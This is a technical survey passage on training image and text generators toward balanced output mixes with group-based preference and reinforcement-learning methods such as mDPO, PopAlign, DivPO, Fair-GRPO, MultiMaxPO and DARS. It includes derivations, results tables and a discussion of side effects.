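Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3-8B, a small language model, for a random integer between two limits. In each of about 3,000 training pairs, the winning group of numbers came from a uniform distribution and the losing group from a non-uniform one. They then compared the trained models on 100 new prompts and, for each prompt, counted the model with the higher entropy as the winner.

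mIPO beat IPO on 95% of the prompts, and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. All four methods beat the SFT baseline on at least 98%. Before training, the model strongly favoured 7, and after training with mIPO its answers were much closer to uniform. A win rate does not show how large the differences were, because a tiny lead in entropy counts the same as a large one.

In the story experiment, Wang and colleagues collected more than 8,000 fiction prompts and had Llama 3-8B write five stories for each, asking for a different genre each time: fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. These stories formed the winning sets. An older model, Llama 2-7B, wrote the losing stories without being given a genre. GPT-4o identified the genre of each story generated after training and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about its quality.

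| Method | Divergence from equal genre shares | Quality, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.170 | 10.57 |
| mDPO, sets of three | 0.126 | 10.67 |
| mDPO, sets of five | 0.142 | 11.48 |
| IPO | 0.125 | 10.62 |
| mIPO, sets of three | 0.094 | 11.19 |
| mIPO, sets of five | 0.050 | 10.81 |

Every group method came closer to equal shares than its single-output version, and none lost quality. Larger sets didn't always help, since mDPO's genre mix was more even with sets of three than with sets of five. The group methods also trained on more stories. From each pair of sets, DPO used one winning and one losing story, while mDPO used three or five of each.

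#### Ordinary quality data

Comparing groups can also help when the only goal is better answers. Wang and colleagues collected answers to general instructions from Llama 3-70B and Llama 3-8B, and labeled every answer from the larger model as better. Many of these labels are wrong for individual pairs, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. On these data, training on comparisons between sets of two and three answers worked better than training on comparisons between single answers.

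When GPT-4o instead supplied the labels by judging the actual answers, the advantage disappeared. Sets of two did slightly better than single answers, but Wang and colleagues conclude that groups have no advantage without label noise.

Averaging explains this well. If the larger model's answer is better in 60% of single comparisons and quality follows a bell curve, five of its answers have a higher total quality than five rival answers about 71% of the time, so the labels for sets contain fewer errors. Adding up individual scores is the right way to measure a set here, though not when the preference is for a mix.

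### Where the derivation goes wrong

The formula for $r(x,G)$ holds for the best possible distribution over whole sets, in which one output may depend on another. Suppose the base model draws women half the time, a mixed pair earns a reward of 1, a uniform pair earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The best distribution over pairs then produces mixed pairs 73% of the time by making the second picture depend on the first. A generator that draws each picture independently produces mixed pairs at most 50% of the time.

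Both teams apply the formula to a generator that samples each output independently, so the probability of a set is a product of single-output probabilities. Substituting this product reduces the set score from the flexible function at the start of the derivation to a sum or average of single-output scores, which cannot rank a mixed pair above both uniform pairs.

A model with two categories shows what this does to training. Neither paper contains the calculations that follow. Let training change only the share of women, from $p_0$ in the base model to $p$, without changing how likely different pictures of women are relative to each other, or different pictures of men. Every picture of a woman then has the log-ratio $\log(p/p_0)$, and every picture of a man has $\log((1-p)/(1-p_0))$. If winning sets contain half women and losing sets a share $q$, the difference between the two averages is

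$$\left(\tfrac12 - q\right)\left(\log\frac{p}{p_0} - \log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right) = \left(\tfrac12 - q\right)\big(\operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} p_0\big),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log(p/(1-p))$. The mDPO loss is therefore

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\left(\tfrac12 - q\right)\big(\operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} p_0\big)\Big).$$

If losing sets contain fewer women than men, this loss keeps falling as $p$ rises past an even mix towards 100%, as in the earlier doctor example. PopAlign's original objective for sets has the same problem, because using a sum instead of an average only multiplies the difference by the set size.

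mIPO does have a stopping point, but $\tau$ helps to determine where it lies. For the doctor example, with 6% women in the base model and the losing sets, mIPO would stop at 99.98% women with $\tau = 0.1$, the value in the number experiment. It would stop at an even mix only with $\tau$ at about 0.41.

#### When the losing sets are skewed both ways

Now suppose that half of the losing sets show only women and the other half show only men, while every winning set is mixed. These labels express a preference for an even mix as clearly as comparisons can. With $d = \operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} p_0$, the average mDPO loss becomes

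$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta d}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta d}{2}\right),$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$, or $p = p_0$. Comparisons with all-male sets push the share of women up, comparisons with all-female sets push it down, and the two cancel out. A generator that starts at 6% women would stay at 6%, even though all of its training data favour mixed sets.

#### Why PopAlign's approximation does better

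PopAlign's loss for single images behaves differently when the losing images come from the base model. With $\beta' = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, the term for a picture of a woman contains

$$\sigma\left(\log \frac{p}{p_0}\right) = \frac{p}{p + p_0}.$$

This can be read as an estimate of the probability that a picture of a woman came from a winning set. In a pool with equal numbers of winning and losing images, the true probability is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.06)$, or 89%, and the estimate is correct when $p = 0.5$. For pictures of men, the true probability is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.94)$, or 35%, and the estimate is again correct when $p = 0.5$. Accurate estimates minimise this kind of loss, so the optimum is an even mix. If the winning sets contained 30% women, the optimum would be 30% women.

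Ordinary DPO can reach the same optimum if it trains on random pairs, each with one picture from a winning set and one from a losing set. The table gives the optimal share of women for the doctor example under each loss.

| Training loss | $\beta$ or $\beta'$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ or $\beta'$ = 1 | $\beta$ or $\beta'$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on random pairs from the two sets | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| PopAlign's loss for single images, $\mu = 0$ | 76% | 50% | 23% |
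| mDPO | towards 100% | towards 100% | towards 100% |

SFT on the winning sets has no such weight, and its optimum is always 50%.

PopAlign's advantage thus comes from a step that Li and colleagues took to save memory. The advantage also depends on the weight. If $\mu$ is the batch average, as in their experiments, and is treated as fixed within each step, the optimum at $\beta' = 1$ would be about 44%. The calculation can't predict the result for SDXL, where the loss applies to single denoising steps and $\beta$ is 5,000, but it is consistent with the finding that a larger $\beta$ leaves a wider gap.

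The source of the losing sets is just as important. If half of them are all-female and half are all-male, DPO on random pairs and PopAlign's loss also leave the model at $p_0$. When the losing sets come from the base model, the difference between the winning and losing shares shows how far the model is from the target. PopAlign learns a correction for that distance, the log-ratio bonus described earlier, rather than a general preference for mixed sets.

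A test with artificial data by Li and colleagues illustrates another advantage of PopAlign over SFT. In place of image categories, they used three bell curves for a common group, a rare group and an unrelated group absent from the preference data. Both methods balanced the common and rare groups, but SFT nearly eliminated the unrelated one. In the simple version with $\beta' = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, PopAlign's optimum leaves the unrelated group's share unchanged at about 24%.

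### What else could explain the gains

If the mDPO loss has the wrong optimum, something else must explain the method's good results, and the balanced data is part of the explanation. In the doctor example, the winning pictures come from a balanced set and the losing ones from the base model. Among pairs with one woman and one man, the woman wins 94% of the time. The labels therefore strongly favor women even though the pictures are equally good. This offsets the base model's skew, so even single comparisons can move the mix. In the number experiment, ordinary DPO and IPO trained on such data both did far better than the SFT baseline.

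Early stopping may prevent the overshoot. In the two-category model, mDPO and DPO on random pairs initially push the share of women up equally hard on average, so a developer who stops training soon enough can end near an even mix with either loss. Li and colleagues trained for only 750 iterations, and Wang and colleagues trained their number models for 500 steps, so these models may not have reached their optima.

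The number experiments also included the log-likelihood term mentioned earlier, which rewards imitation. Wang and colleagues found that without it, the model tended to give numbers outside the requested range. This makes sense because the group loss compares only numbers that appear in the training sets and does not limit others.

If the imitation term was computed on the uniform groups, its effect on the mix depends on the losing groups, which Wang and colleagues describe only as non-uniform. If the losing groups were skewed equally often in each direction, as in the two-category case with all-male and all-female sets, the term would raise a 6% share to about 48% with mDPO's published settings but only to 6.5% with mIPO's, so imitation alone would not explain mIPO's success. If all the losing groups instead had the base model's skew, the term would be too weak to stop mDPO from overshooting,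 and only the end of training would stop it.

The mDPO story experiment had no imitation term, but genre shares still became more even than with DPO. The larger number of stories in each training step may have helped, because averaging over several stories gives a steadier signal.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving DPO as many outputs per step as mDPO, training both until the share of women in their outputs stops changing, and publishing that share for each occupation. They could also train on losing sets with opposite skews. If this training moved a generator from 6% women to an even mix without an imitation term, the two-category analysis would be missing something important.

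### Choosing single outputs by looking at a group

Another way to use groups is to keep ordinary DPO and change how the developer selects each pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this in four steps:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores each of them.
2. A threshold $\rho$ separates good answers from poor ones. With $\rho$ = 30%, the good answers are those in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the poor ones are those in the bottom 30%.
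3. The most unusual good answer becomes the winner, and the most common poor answer becomes the loser.
4. The model trains on this pair with the standard DPO loss.

At $\rho$ = 0, the method, called DivPO, selects the best and worst answers, as DPO often does. An answer can count as unusual because the model rarely gives it, because its words are rare in the pool, or because another language model judges it different.

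#### Random people

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Any answer in the right format got a reward of 1, so all valid answers tied, and DivPO chose between them only by rarity.

The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers.

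| Model | Average share of different values | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pool | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, new pools during training | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, fixed pool | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, new pools during training | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The DivPO rows use word frequency to measure rarity. The 45.6% gain that Lanchantin and colleagues report is the difference in percentage points between DivPO's 54.1% and DPO's 8.5%. DivPO's share of different values was more than six times as large as DPO's. The untrained model's figure overstates its diversity, because fewer than half of its answers were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

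DivPO did better when the model kept producing new pools. If it were used to balance pictures of women and men, a fixed pool from a generator that draws few women would always make a picture of a woman the winner, and training could overshoot as it does with mDPO. With new pools, pictures of men would become the unusual ones once women were in the majority, and the preference would reverse. The DPO loss still compares two single outputs, but which one is labeled the winner depends on what else the model produces.

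#### Words and stories

The other tests had no fixed set of correct answers. Lanchantin and colleagues asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and trained on a pool of 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles. With $\rho$ = 30%, DivPO's answers contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from DPO used 31 distinct words, and 11 of the answers included "witness". DivPO used 58 distinct words with the same average quality score.

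The original model then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list of words. At $\rho$ = 10%, the stories based on DivPO's lists used 4% more distinct words than those based on DPO's lists, and scored almost the same for quality. At $\rho$ = 50%, they used 30% more, but the quality score fell by 7%. The developer can therefore use $\rho$ to choose how much quality to give up for variety.

However, DivPO cannot aim for an arbitrary mix. It favours whatever is rare, which pushes towards equal shares, so a developer who wanted 20% women would need a different rule. Producing as many different values as possible is also not always the right goal. For example, people invented to resemble a real population would often share common names and come from the same large cities.

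The method also needs a pool that already contains unusual outputs. If six of 100 pictures of doctors show women, it could pick one of those six as the winner, provided the developer measured rarity by perceived gender and not by, say, an odd background. If none of 100 pictures of engineers show women, it would have no picture of a woman to pick, whereas PopAlign gets one by naming the gender in the prompt.

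Later methods reward variety directly rather than through the choice of pairs. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds a separate reward for differences within a group, because pairwise preferences alone may lead a model to give only a few kinds of answer. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) scores each output for usefulness and the whole group for diversity.

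## Reinforcement learning with rewards computed on groups

PopAlign and mDPO train on fixed sets of outputs, whereas reinforcement learning draws new outputs from the current model at every step. A reward that depends on the whole group can therefore favour pictures of women while they are rare and stop favouring them once the mix is even.

A reward computed on a group is hard to use because training changes the probability of each output separately. Most of the methods described here build on GRPO, in which the model produces a group of outputs for one prompt. To compute each output's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every output receives the group's score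 as its reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Researchers call this problem credit assignment. One solution is to calculate how the group's score would change without a given picture. Suppose the score is the Simpson index, which is 0.18 for a group of pictures of nine men and one woman. Without the woman's picture, the index would be 0, so her picture contributes 0.18. Without one of the men's pictures, it would be 0.198, so each man's picture contributes about −0.02.

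### Two earlier methods

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) controlled the mix of a language model's outputs in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. A developer can require that every text has some property, or that a given share of texts has it, for instance that half of the model's biographies are about women. Many distributions meet such a requirement, so the method picks the one closest to the base model in KL divergence:

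$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda \phi(y)},$$

where $\phi(y)$ is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and the program chooses $\lambda$ to produce the required share. If 6% of the base model's biographies were about women, a share of half would need $\lambda = \ln(94/6) = 2.75$. This is the log-ratio bonus of 0.275 from the doctor example, divided by its $\beta$ of 0.1.

Training then gives each sampled text the weight $p(y)/\pi(y)$. At the start, a biography of a woman has a weight of 0.5/0.06 = 8.3 and a biography of a man has a weight of 0.5/0.94 = 0.53. Each text gets its own credit, and training still stops at the target because both weights approach 1 as the share of women approaches half.

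In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image generators to produce a target mix of people. In simplified form, the generator draws a batch of pictures, a classifier estimates each person's category, and the program then assigns categories so that the batch meets the target with as little change as possible. If the batch shows nine men and one woman and the target is an even split, the program keeps the labels of the woman and five men, and relabels as women the four men whom the classifier rates closest to women. Training then changes the generator so that the classifier would give its pictures the new labels. The target can also be uneven. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race.

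This method needs a classifier that can indicate how to alter a picture to change its label, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the label or score.

### Counting the categories in a group

Fair-GRPO, the training method that Chen and colleagues published with their audit, assigns credit by counting. The generator draws 20 pictures for a prompt, and a classifier labels the gender, age group and race of each person. If $n$ of $N$ pictures fall into a category, each picture in that category earns

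$$\log\frac{N-n}{n}.$$

A tiny constant in the numerator and denominator prevents division by zero. With nine men and one woman, the woman's picture gets a reward of $\ln 9 = 2.20$ and each man's picture gets −2.20. The group's average is −1.76, so the woman's picture is 3.95 above average and each man's picture is 0.44 below. With six men and four women, the rewards shrink to −0.41 for each man's picture and 0.41 for each woman's, and with five of each they are zero. If women became the majority, the signs would reverse.

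With five racial categories, equal shares would give every picture a reward of $\ln 4$, so the program subtracts the average reward over the categories to make it zero. It limits each result to between −5 and 5, then adds the rewards for gender, age and race.

When every picture in a group shows the same gender, they all get the same gender reward, so the reward carries no information about gender. A generator that draws women 6% of the time produces only men in 29% of groups of 20. If it never draws women, this happens in every group.

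For other targets, Chen and colleagues propose the reward $\log(N t_k/n_k)$, where $t_k$ is the target share of category $k$ and $n_k$ is its count. With a target of 20% women, one woman among ten people would earn $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and each man $\ln(8/9) = -0.12$. With equal target shares, this formula matches the original reward only when the group is balanced, although they describe the original as that special case. For nine men and one woman, the general formula gives the woman 1.61 and each man −0.59, while the original gives 2.20 and −2.20. All of their experiments aim for equal shares.

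#### Results for Fair-GRPO

Chen and colleagues used the fairness score from their audit, which combines diversity on neutral prompts with the near-worst result on loaded words. Fair-GRPO raised this score from 0.521 to 0.677 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.655 to 0.788 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the best of four earlier methods reached 0.708.

The improvement did not extend to every prompt. The table shows the share of the rarer gender in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The shares are calculated from the published entropies, which do not show which gender is rarer.

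| Word in the prompt | Before training | After Fair-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 0.5% | 9% |
| intelligent | 2.5% | 9% |
| successful | 8% | 5.5% |
| professional | 27% | 21% |

The age mix also became less even for "successful" and "professional". Fair-GRPO trained on neutral prompts, so training could not directly correct the mix for these words.

Chen and colleagues used the same classifier to compute both the training reward and the final fairness score. They argue that the generator did not exploit weaknesses in the reward, since the fairness score rose along with it. But both would also have risen if the generator had learned to produce pictures that the classifier mislabels. A test with an independent classifier would distinguish these possibilities.

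### Rewarding the best example of each category

MultiMaxPO trains a generator on the reward by Onoda and colleagues described earlier, which adds up the group's highest score for each category. In each category, only the highest-scoring image gets credit, equal to its margin over the second-highest score. The table shows this calculation for one woman and three men.

| Picture | Score for "woman" | Score for "man" | Credit |
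|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Picture 1 gets a credit of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, because without it the best example of a woman would be picture 2. Picture 4 gets 0.05, because picture 3 is nearly as good a replacement. If the group contained another picture of a woman with a score of 0.85, the credit for picture 1 would fall to 0.05.

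#### Why equal shares are the optimum

Suppose that every image belongs clearly to one category, and that the generator draws category $d$ with probability $q_d$. A group of $k$ independent images misses the category with probability $(1-q_d)^k$. The expected number of categories in the group is therefore

$$\sum_d \left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right].$$

By the theorem mentioned earlier, this total is constant at $k = 1$ and, for larger $k$, is highest only when all shares are equal. The slope for each category is $k(1-q_d)^{k-1}$, which falls as the category becomes more common. Moving a little probability from a common category to a rarer one therefore raises the total until all shares are equal. With groups of five and 6% women, the slope is 3.9 for women and 0.00006 for men.

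For two categories and $k = 2$, the formula becomes $1 + 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of women. This is the earlier group reward for mixed pairs plus a constant.

A developer can aim for other shares by giving the categories different weights. With two categories, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{w_W}{w_M}\right)^{1/(k-1)},$$

where $w_W$ and $w_M$ are the weights for women and men. A target of 20% women needs a weight for men that is four times the weight for women at $k = 2$, but 256 times at $k = 5$. As the groups grow, almost any group contains both categories, so the weights have less effect. Onoda and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a simulation but used equal weights for all their image experiments.

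The generator draws 16 candidates per prompt, and the program averages each image's credit over many smaller groups of size $k$. It then divides the credits for each category by their standard deviation and adds the results. The objective also includes a KL penalty.

#### Two controlled tests

In the simplest test, which used no images, a model chose among nine clusters of points. It initially picked the rarest cluster 1% of the time. After training with $k = 16$, it picked that cluster 11% of the time, or about one ninth. As the theorem predicts, the mix did not become more even with $k = 1$. It was nearly even from $k = 4$ upwards.

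In the second test, Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on seven colour categories, such as red, warm and dark grey. A fixed rule divided each pixel among the colours, which avoided errors from a learned classifier. They then generated 12 images for each new prompt, took the best score for each colour and averaged these scores. The average was 0.236 for the base model, 0.370 after training with $k = 7$ and 0.227 after training with each image scored on its own.

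#### Results for race and gender

For people, Onoda and colleagues trained with category scores from CLIP. They drew 16 pictures for each of 200 occupations that were not in the training prompts, and pooled all the pictures. Their Fairness Score for $D$ categories with shares $p_d$ is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d |p_d - 1/D|}{2(1-1/D)},$$

which is 1 for equal shares and 0 when every picture falls into one category. To test whether the gains depended on CLIP, they also used the FairFace classifier and a vision-language model, neither of which had a role in training. These are the scores under FairFace:

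| Generator and categories | Base model | Count-based credit | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, five races | 0.494 | 0.561 | 0.771 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, race and gender combined | 0.530 | 0.592 | 0.746 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, two genders | 0.823 | 0.600 | 0.808 |
| FLUX.1-dev, five races | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.581 |
| FLUX.1-dev, race and gender combined | 0.416 | 0.473 | 0.523 |

Count-based credit here is a version of Fair-GRPO's reward in the same training program. MultiMaxPO outperformed it in every row, and the order was the same with the other two evaluators. The gains on FLUX.1-dev were smaller, perhaps because each training step used one eighth as many images.

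The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. With three new phrasings of the same occupations, MultiMaxPO's lead over count-based credit on race, as measured with FairFace, shrank from 0.21 to between 0.06 and 0.08.

#### The mix for a single occupation

The improvement looks larger in the pooled scores than it would to a user who repeats one prompt. Across all 200 occupations, the share of people whom FairFace labelled White fell from 57% to 27%, and the share labelled Black rose from 3% to 8%. But the average number of racial categories among the 16 pictures for one occupation rose only from 3.3 to 3.7.

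If every occupation had the new pooled mix, 16 pictures would contain about 4.6 categories on average, compared with 3.8 for the base model's pooled mix. The gap between the pooled mix and the typical occupation grew from about 0.5 to 0.9 categories, so part of the gain must come from occupations whose different skews cancel out in the pool, as in OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o.

The pattern is stronger for the ten combinations of race and gender. Their pooled score rose from 0.530 to 0.746, but the average number of combinations in 16 pictures rose only from 4.5 to 4.6. The main gain for single occupations was in the rarest combination, which appeared at least once for 24% of occupations, up from 13.5% before training.

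The training prompts described only "a person", while the tests named occupations, so no reward applied to the mix for an underwriter or an engineer. The reward did not cause the problem, because the program computes it separately for each prompt.

#### Why gender improved less

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the pooled gender mix for occupations was already close to even, so there was little to improve. On FLUX.1-dev, men made up 65% of the people in the occupation pictures, and training on neutral prompts left that share unchanged. Onoda and colleagues traced this to the training prompts, for which the base model drew 91% women. Training therefore taught the generator to draw more men, even though the occupation pictures already had too many. With count-based credit, the share of men in those pictures rose to 71%.

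When they trained on occupations instead, MultiMaxPO raised the Fairness Score for gender from 0.705 to 0.795. Count-based credit raised it only to 0.762, but produced both genders within 16 pictures for 61% of occupations, compared with 56% for MultiMaxPO and 52% for the base model. The better method therefore depends on whether the goal is an even total or a mixed set for each prompt.

The rescaling step may also weaken MultiMaxPO when there are only two categories. Suppose the classifier is certain about every picture, $k$ is 2, and a group of 16 contains four women. Before the program divides by the standard deviation, each woman's picture gets a total credit of 0.46 and each man's gets −0.15, which is the right signal. After the division, a woman's picture gets 1.73 for "woman" and −1.73 for "man", which add up to zero. The men's credits also cancel, and the same happens in any group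 with at least two women and two men. Onoda and colleagues report this cancellation for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. Real classifier scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so part of the signal remains. With five racial categories, the credits generally don't cancel.

#### Was the comparison with counting fair?

Onoda and colleagues give two reasons why count-based credit produced weaker results. Assigning each picture to its most likely category discards partial evidence for the other categories, and a category with no pictures can't receive any credit.

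Another problem with their version of the count formula is that the average it subtracts includes empty categories. With 16 pictures, each empty category adds 16.6 to the sum used for that average. For "underwriter", the base model drew 11 people labelled White, four labelled Latino and one labelled Indian. The two empty categories raise the average so much that the White and Latino pictures get the same reward, the minimum of −5, although there are nearly three times as many White people. If three categories are empty, every picture gets −5 and the group provides no signal.

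This can't be the whole explanation for MultiMaxPO's lead. Onoda and colleagues also tried two versions that add up the classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels, so that no category is completely empty. Neither did better than ordinary counting.

### Comparing a large batch with real images

A developer can avoid naming categories by asking how closely the generated pictures resemble a collection of real ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for this. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of those features in the two collections. For a single feature with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the distance is

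$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

A lower distance means a closer match. Researchers usually calculate FID from 50,000 images, which would be far too slow for every training step and would produce only one number for all of them. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore change a small part of a large batch:

1. The generator draws a reference batch of 5,000 images, with equal numbers from each class of object.
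2. It draws 50 new images, which replace 50 images of the same classes in the batch.
3. The program calculates the FID of the altered batch against real images. All 50 new images receive the negative of this distance as their reward.
4. The program compares the rewards of many such replacements and trains on the best quarter of the new images.
5. Every ten steps, the current generator draws a new reference batch.

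An example with one feature shows how this could change a mix. The feature is 1 for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man. If 6% of 5,000 generated doctors are women and half of the real photographs show women, the distance is 0.263. Suppose 50 new pictures, 25 of them of women, replace 50 that include three women. The share of women rises to 6.4%, and the distance falls to 0.255. All 50 new pictures receive the same reward, whether they show men or women, so the credit is cruder than in MultiMaxPO. The credit becomes useful only over many replacements, because groups with more women tend to score higher.

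#### The measured gains

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted by object. The FID of the generator SiT fell from 8.30 to 5.77 after 450 training steps. A second distance, based on features from another network, fell from 230 to 165, so the improvement did not come merely from exploiting the features used by FID. Training the same generator on a score for single images instead raised the FID to 34.26, and the pictures became less varied and developed odd rainbow patterns.

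The improvement depends on how the generator makes its pictures. Training adds random noise at each step from the initial noise to the picture. Most products use a faster procedure without this added noise, and with it the trained model's gains were negligible. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore also used the reward to choose how to average several saved versions of a model, which doesn't require added noise. This reduced the FID of another generator, EDM2-XS, from 3.74 to 3.52, and that of the larger EDM2-S from 2.57 to 2.52.

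#### The data as the target

Matching real images also reproduces their mix. If 20% of the doctors in the reference photographs were women, the reward would favour women until they made up about 20% of the generated doctors, and then favour men. A developer who wants the pictures to reflect the profession would need reference photographs that do, and photographs from the internet may not. A developer who wants equal shares would have to select reference photographs with as many women as men.

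The ImageNet experiments measured the overall match, not the mix of people. FID combines that mix with everything else in the pictures, so lighting or background could dominate the reward while the share of women hardly changed. The method replaces each image with another of the same class, so it cannot change the share of each class.

### Dividing the reward by density

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, also do without categories. Their method, DARS, extends the earlier proposal by Sinha and colleagues to divide each outcome's reward by its probability. That proposal needs outcomes that recur, but a generator almost never draws the same picture twice. DARS therefore measures how crowded the surroundings of each picture are. With $z_i$ for the features of picture $i$ and $R_i$ for its reward, it calculates

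$$\rho_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad \tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{\rho_i}.$$

The sum includes the picture itself, so a picture unlike all the others has density $\rho_i = 1$ and keeps its full reward. If ten pictures are nearly identical, each has a density of about 10 and keeps about a tenth of its reward. The width $h$ determines how similar two pictures must be to count as neighbours.

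As in the earlier proposal, dividing by the exact density would make the generator sample in proportion to the reward, and Shekhawat and colleagues prove that no other distribution is stable. Their practical method estimates the density from a small group, so they claim only that it approximates this distribution.

In a test with four equally good regions, GRPO put all its outputs in one region. DARS put between 23.6% and 25.8% in each.

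For images, they trained a language model to rewrite prompts for an unchanged generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the reward combined the match to the original prompt with visual appeal, the effective number of distinct images per prompt rose from 8.8 to 13.0 for one of the two language models, while the match to the prompt stayed at 0.24. CADS, which changes how the generator produces images and needs no training, reached 12.9 with a better match of 0.26.

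The second reward gave the same credit to every image with a match above 0.2. The effective number of distinct images then rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but the average match fell from 0.26 to 0.22. This happened because the method spreads outputs over everything with equal reward, including images that barely pass the threshold.

#### Equal weight for images and for categories

Like MARA, perfect reward-proportional sampling would give equal weight to equally good images, but not to categories. If pictures of male doctors covered three times as much of the feature space as equally good pictures of female doctors, 75% of the doctors sampled would be men.

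DARS could even reduce the share of women. Suppose a group contains 18 pictures of men with very different settings and two nearly identical pictures of women. The women's pictures have a density of about 2 and keep half their reward, while a man's picture with few close neighbours keeps almost all of it. To prevent this, a developer could measure similarity by perceived gender alone. The men's pictures would then have a density of 18 and the women's a density of 2, so density would be the number of pictures of each perceived gender.

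### What a developer has to supply

The four recent methods need different information before training can start.

| Method | Named categories | What judges the images | Resulting target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-GRPO | yes | a classifier that assigns one category | equal shares, or shares that the developer sets |
| MultiMaxPO | yes | a classifier that scores every category | equal shares, or a mix set through weights |
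| Distribution-wise rewards | no | a network that extracts features | the mix in the reference images |
| DARS | no | a reward for single images and a measure of similarity | an even spread over equally good images |

Fair-GRPO suits a developer who can name both the categories and the desired shares, because its general formula takes the shares directly. MultiMaxPO makes better use of uncertain classifications, but its weights for an uneven target also depend on the group size. Reference images remove the need to list categories and can include differences nobody thought to name, though collecting images with the right mix may be harder than writing down percentages. DARS suits someone who wants varied pictures but has no particular mix in mind.

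Researchers wrote the formulas for all these rewards and chose the targets, rather than deriving them from people's judgements of sets. But the same training could use a model fitted to such judgements, as long as its score for a set is not just a sum of scores for single pictures. The program could leave out each picture in turn and use the change in the predicted judgement as that picture's credit. Training this way would show whether people's preferences produce equal shares, the shares of the real workforce or some other mix.

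### Side effects

#### Image quality

Both category methods kept measured quality close to the base model's. Fair-GRPO lowered an automatic aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 5.79 to 5.76, while SFT on the researchers' own image collection lowered it to 5.34. FID improved from 143 to 135, but this may overstate the method's quality. Chen and colleagues calculated FID against a collection of faces they assembled for demographic balance, so a more balanced generator would match it better even if its pictures were no more realistic.

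Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on racial categories with MultiMaxPO raised its average PickScore from 0.784 to 0.793. Two methods that steer the generator without training lowered it to about 0.73. As with PopAlign, part of the small increase may reflect who appears in the pictures.

#### Satisfying the classifier instead of the viewer

A generator can earn a high reward by producing pictures that the classifier mislabels. When Onoda and colleagues increased $k$ from 5 to 13, the Fairness Score rose from 0.664 to 0.703 under CLIP, which had supplied the reward, but fell slightly under the other two evaluators. The researchers therefore set $k$ to the number of categories rather than the value with the highest reward.

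CLIP also makes systematic errors. In a test on real photographs, it labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. Most of the gain for race still seems genuine, because the score rose from 0.284 to 0.695 on the generated pictures that all three evaluators labelled alike.

MultiMaxPO rewards an image for beating the runner-up, so a face that scores 0.99 for a category gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.95. This could push the generator towards faces with exaggerated features that every classifier recognises easily, and agreement between evaluators doesn't rule that out. The evaluators did agree more often after training, which is consistent with exaggeration but would also happen if the pictures became clearer. Onoda and colleagues didn't have people judge the results, and viewers might notice stereotypes that classifiers score highly.

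#### Prompts that name an identity

A group reward can contradict the prompt if a developer applies it where the user has already specified the person. If a user asks for a woman engineer and the generator draws nine women and one man, Fair-GRPO's formula would assign a reward of 2.20 to the picture of the man and −2.20 to each correct picture.

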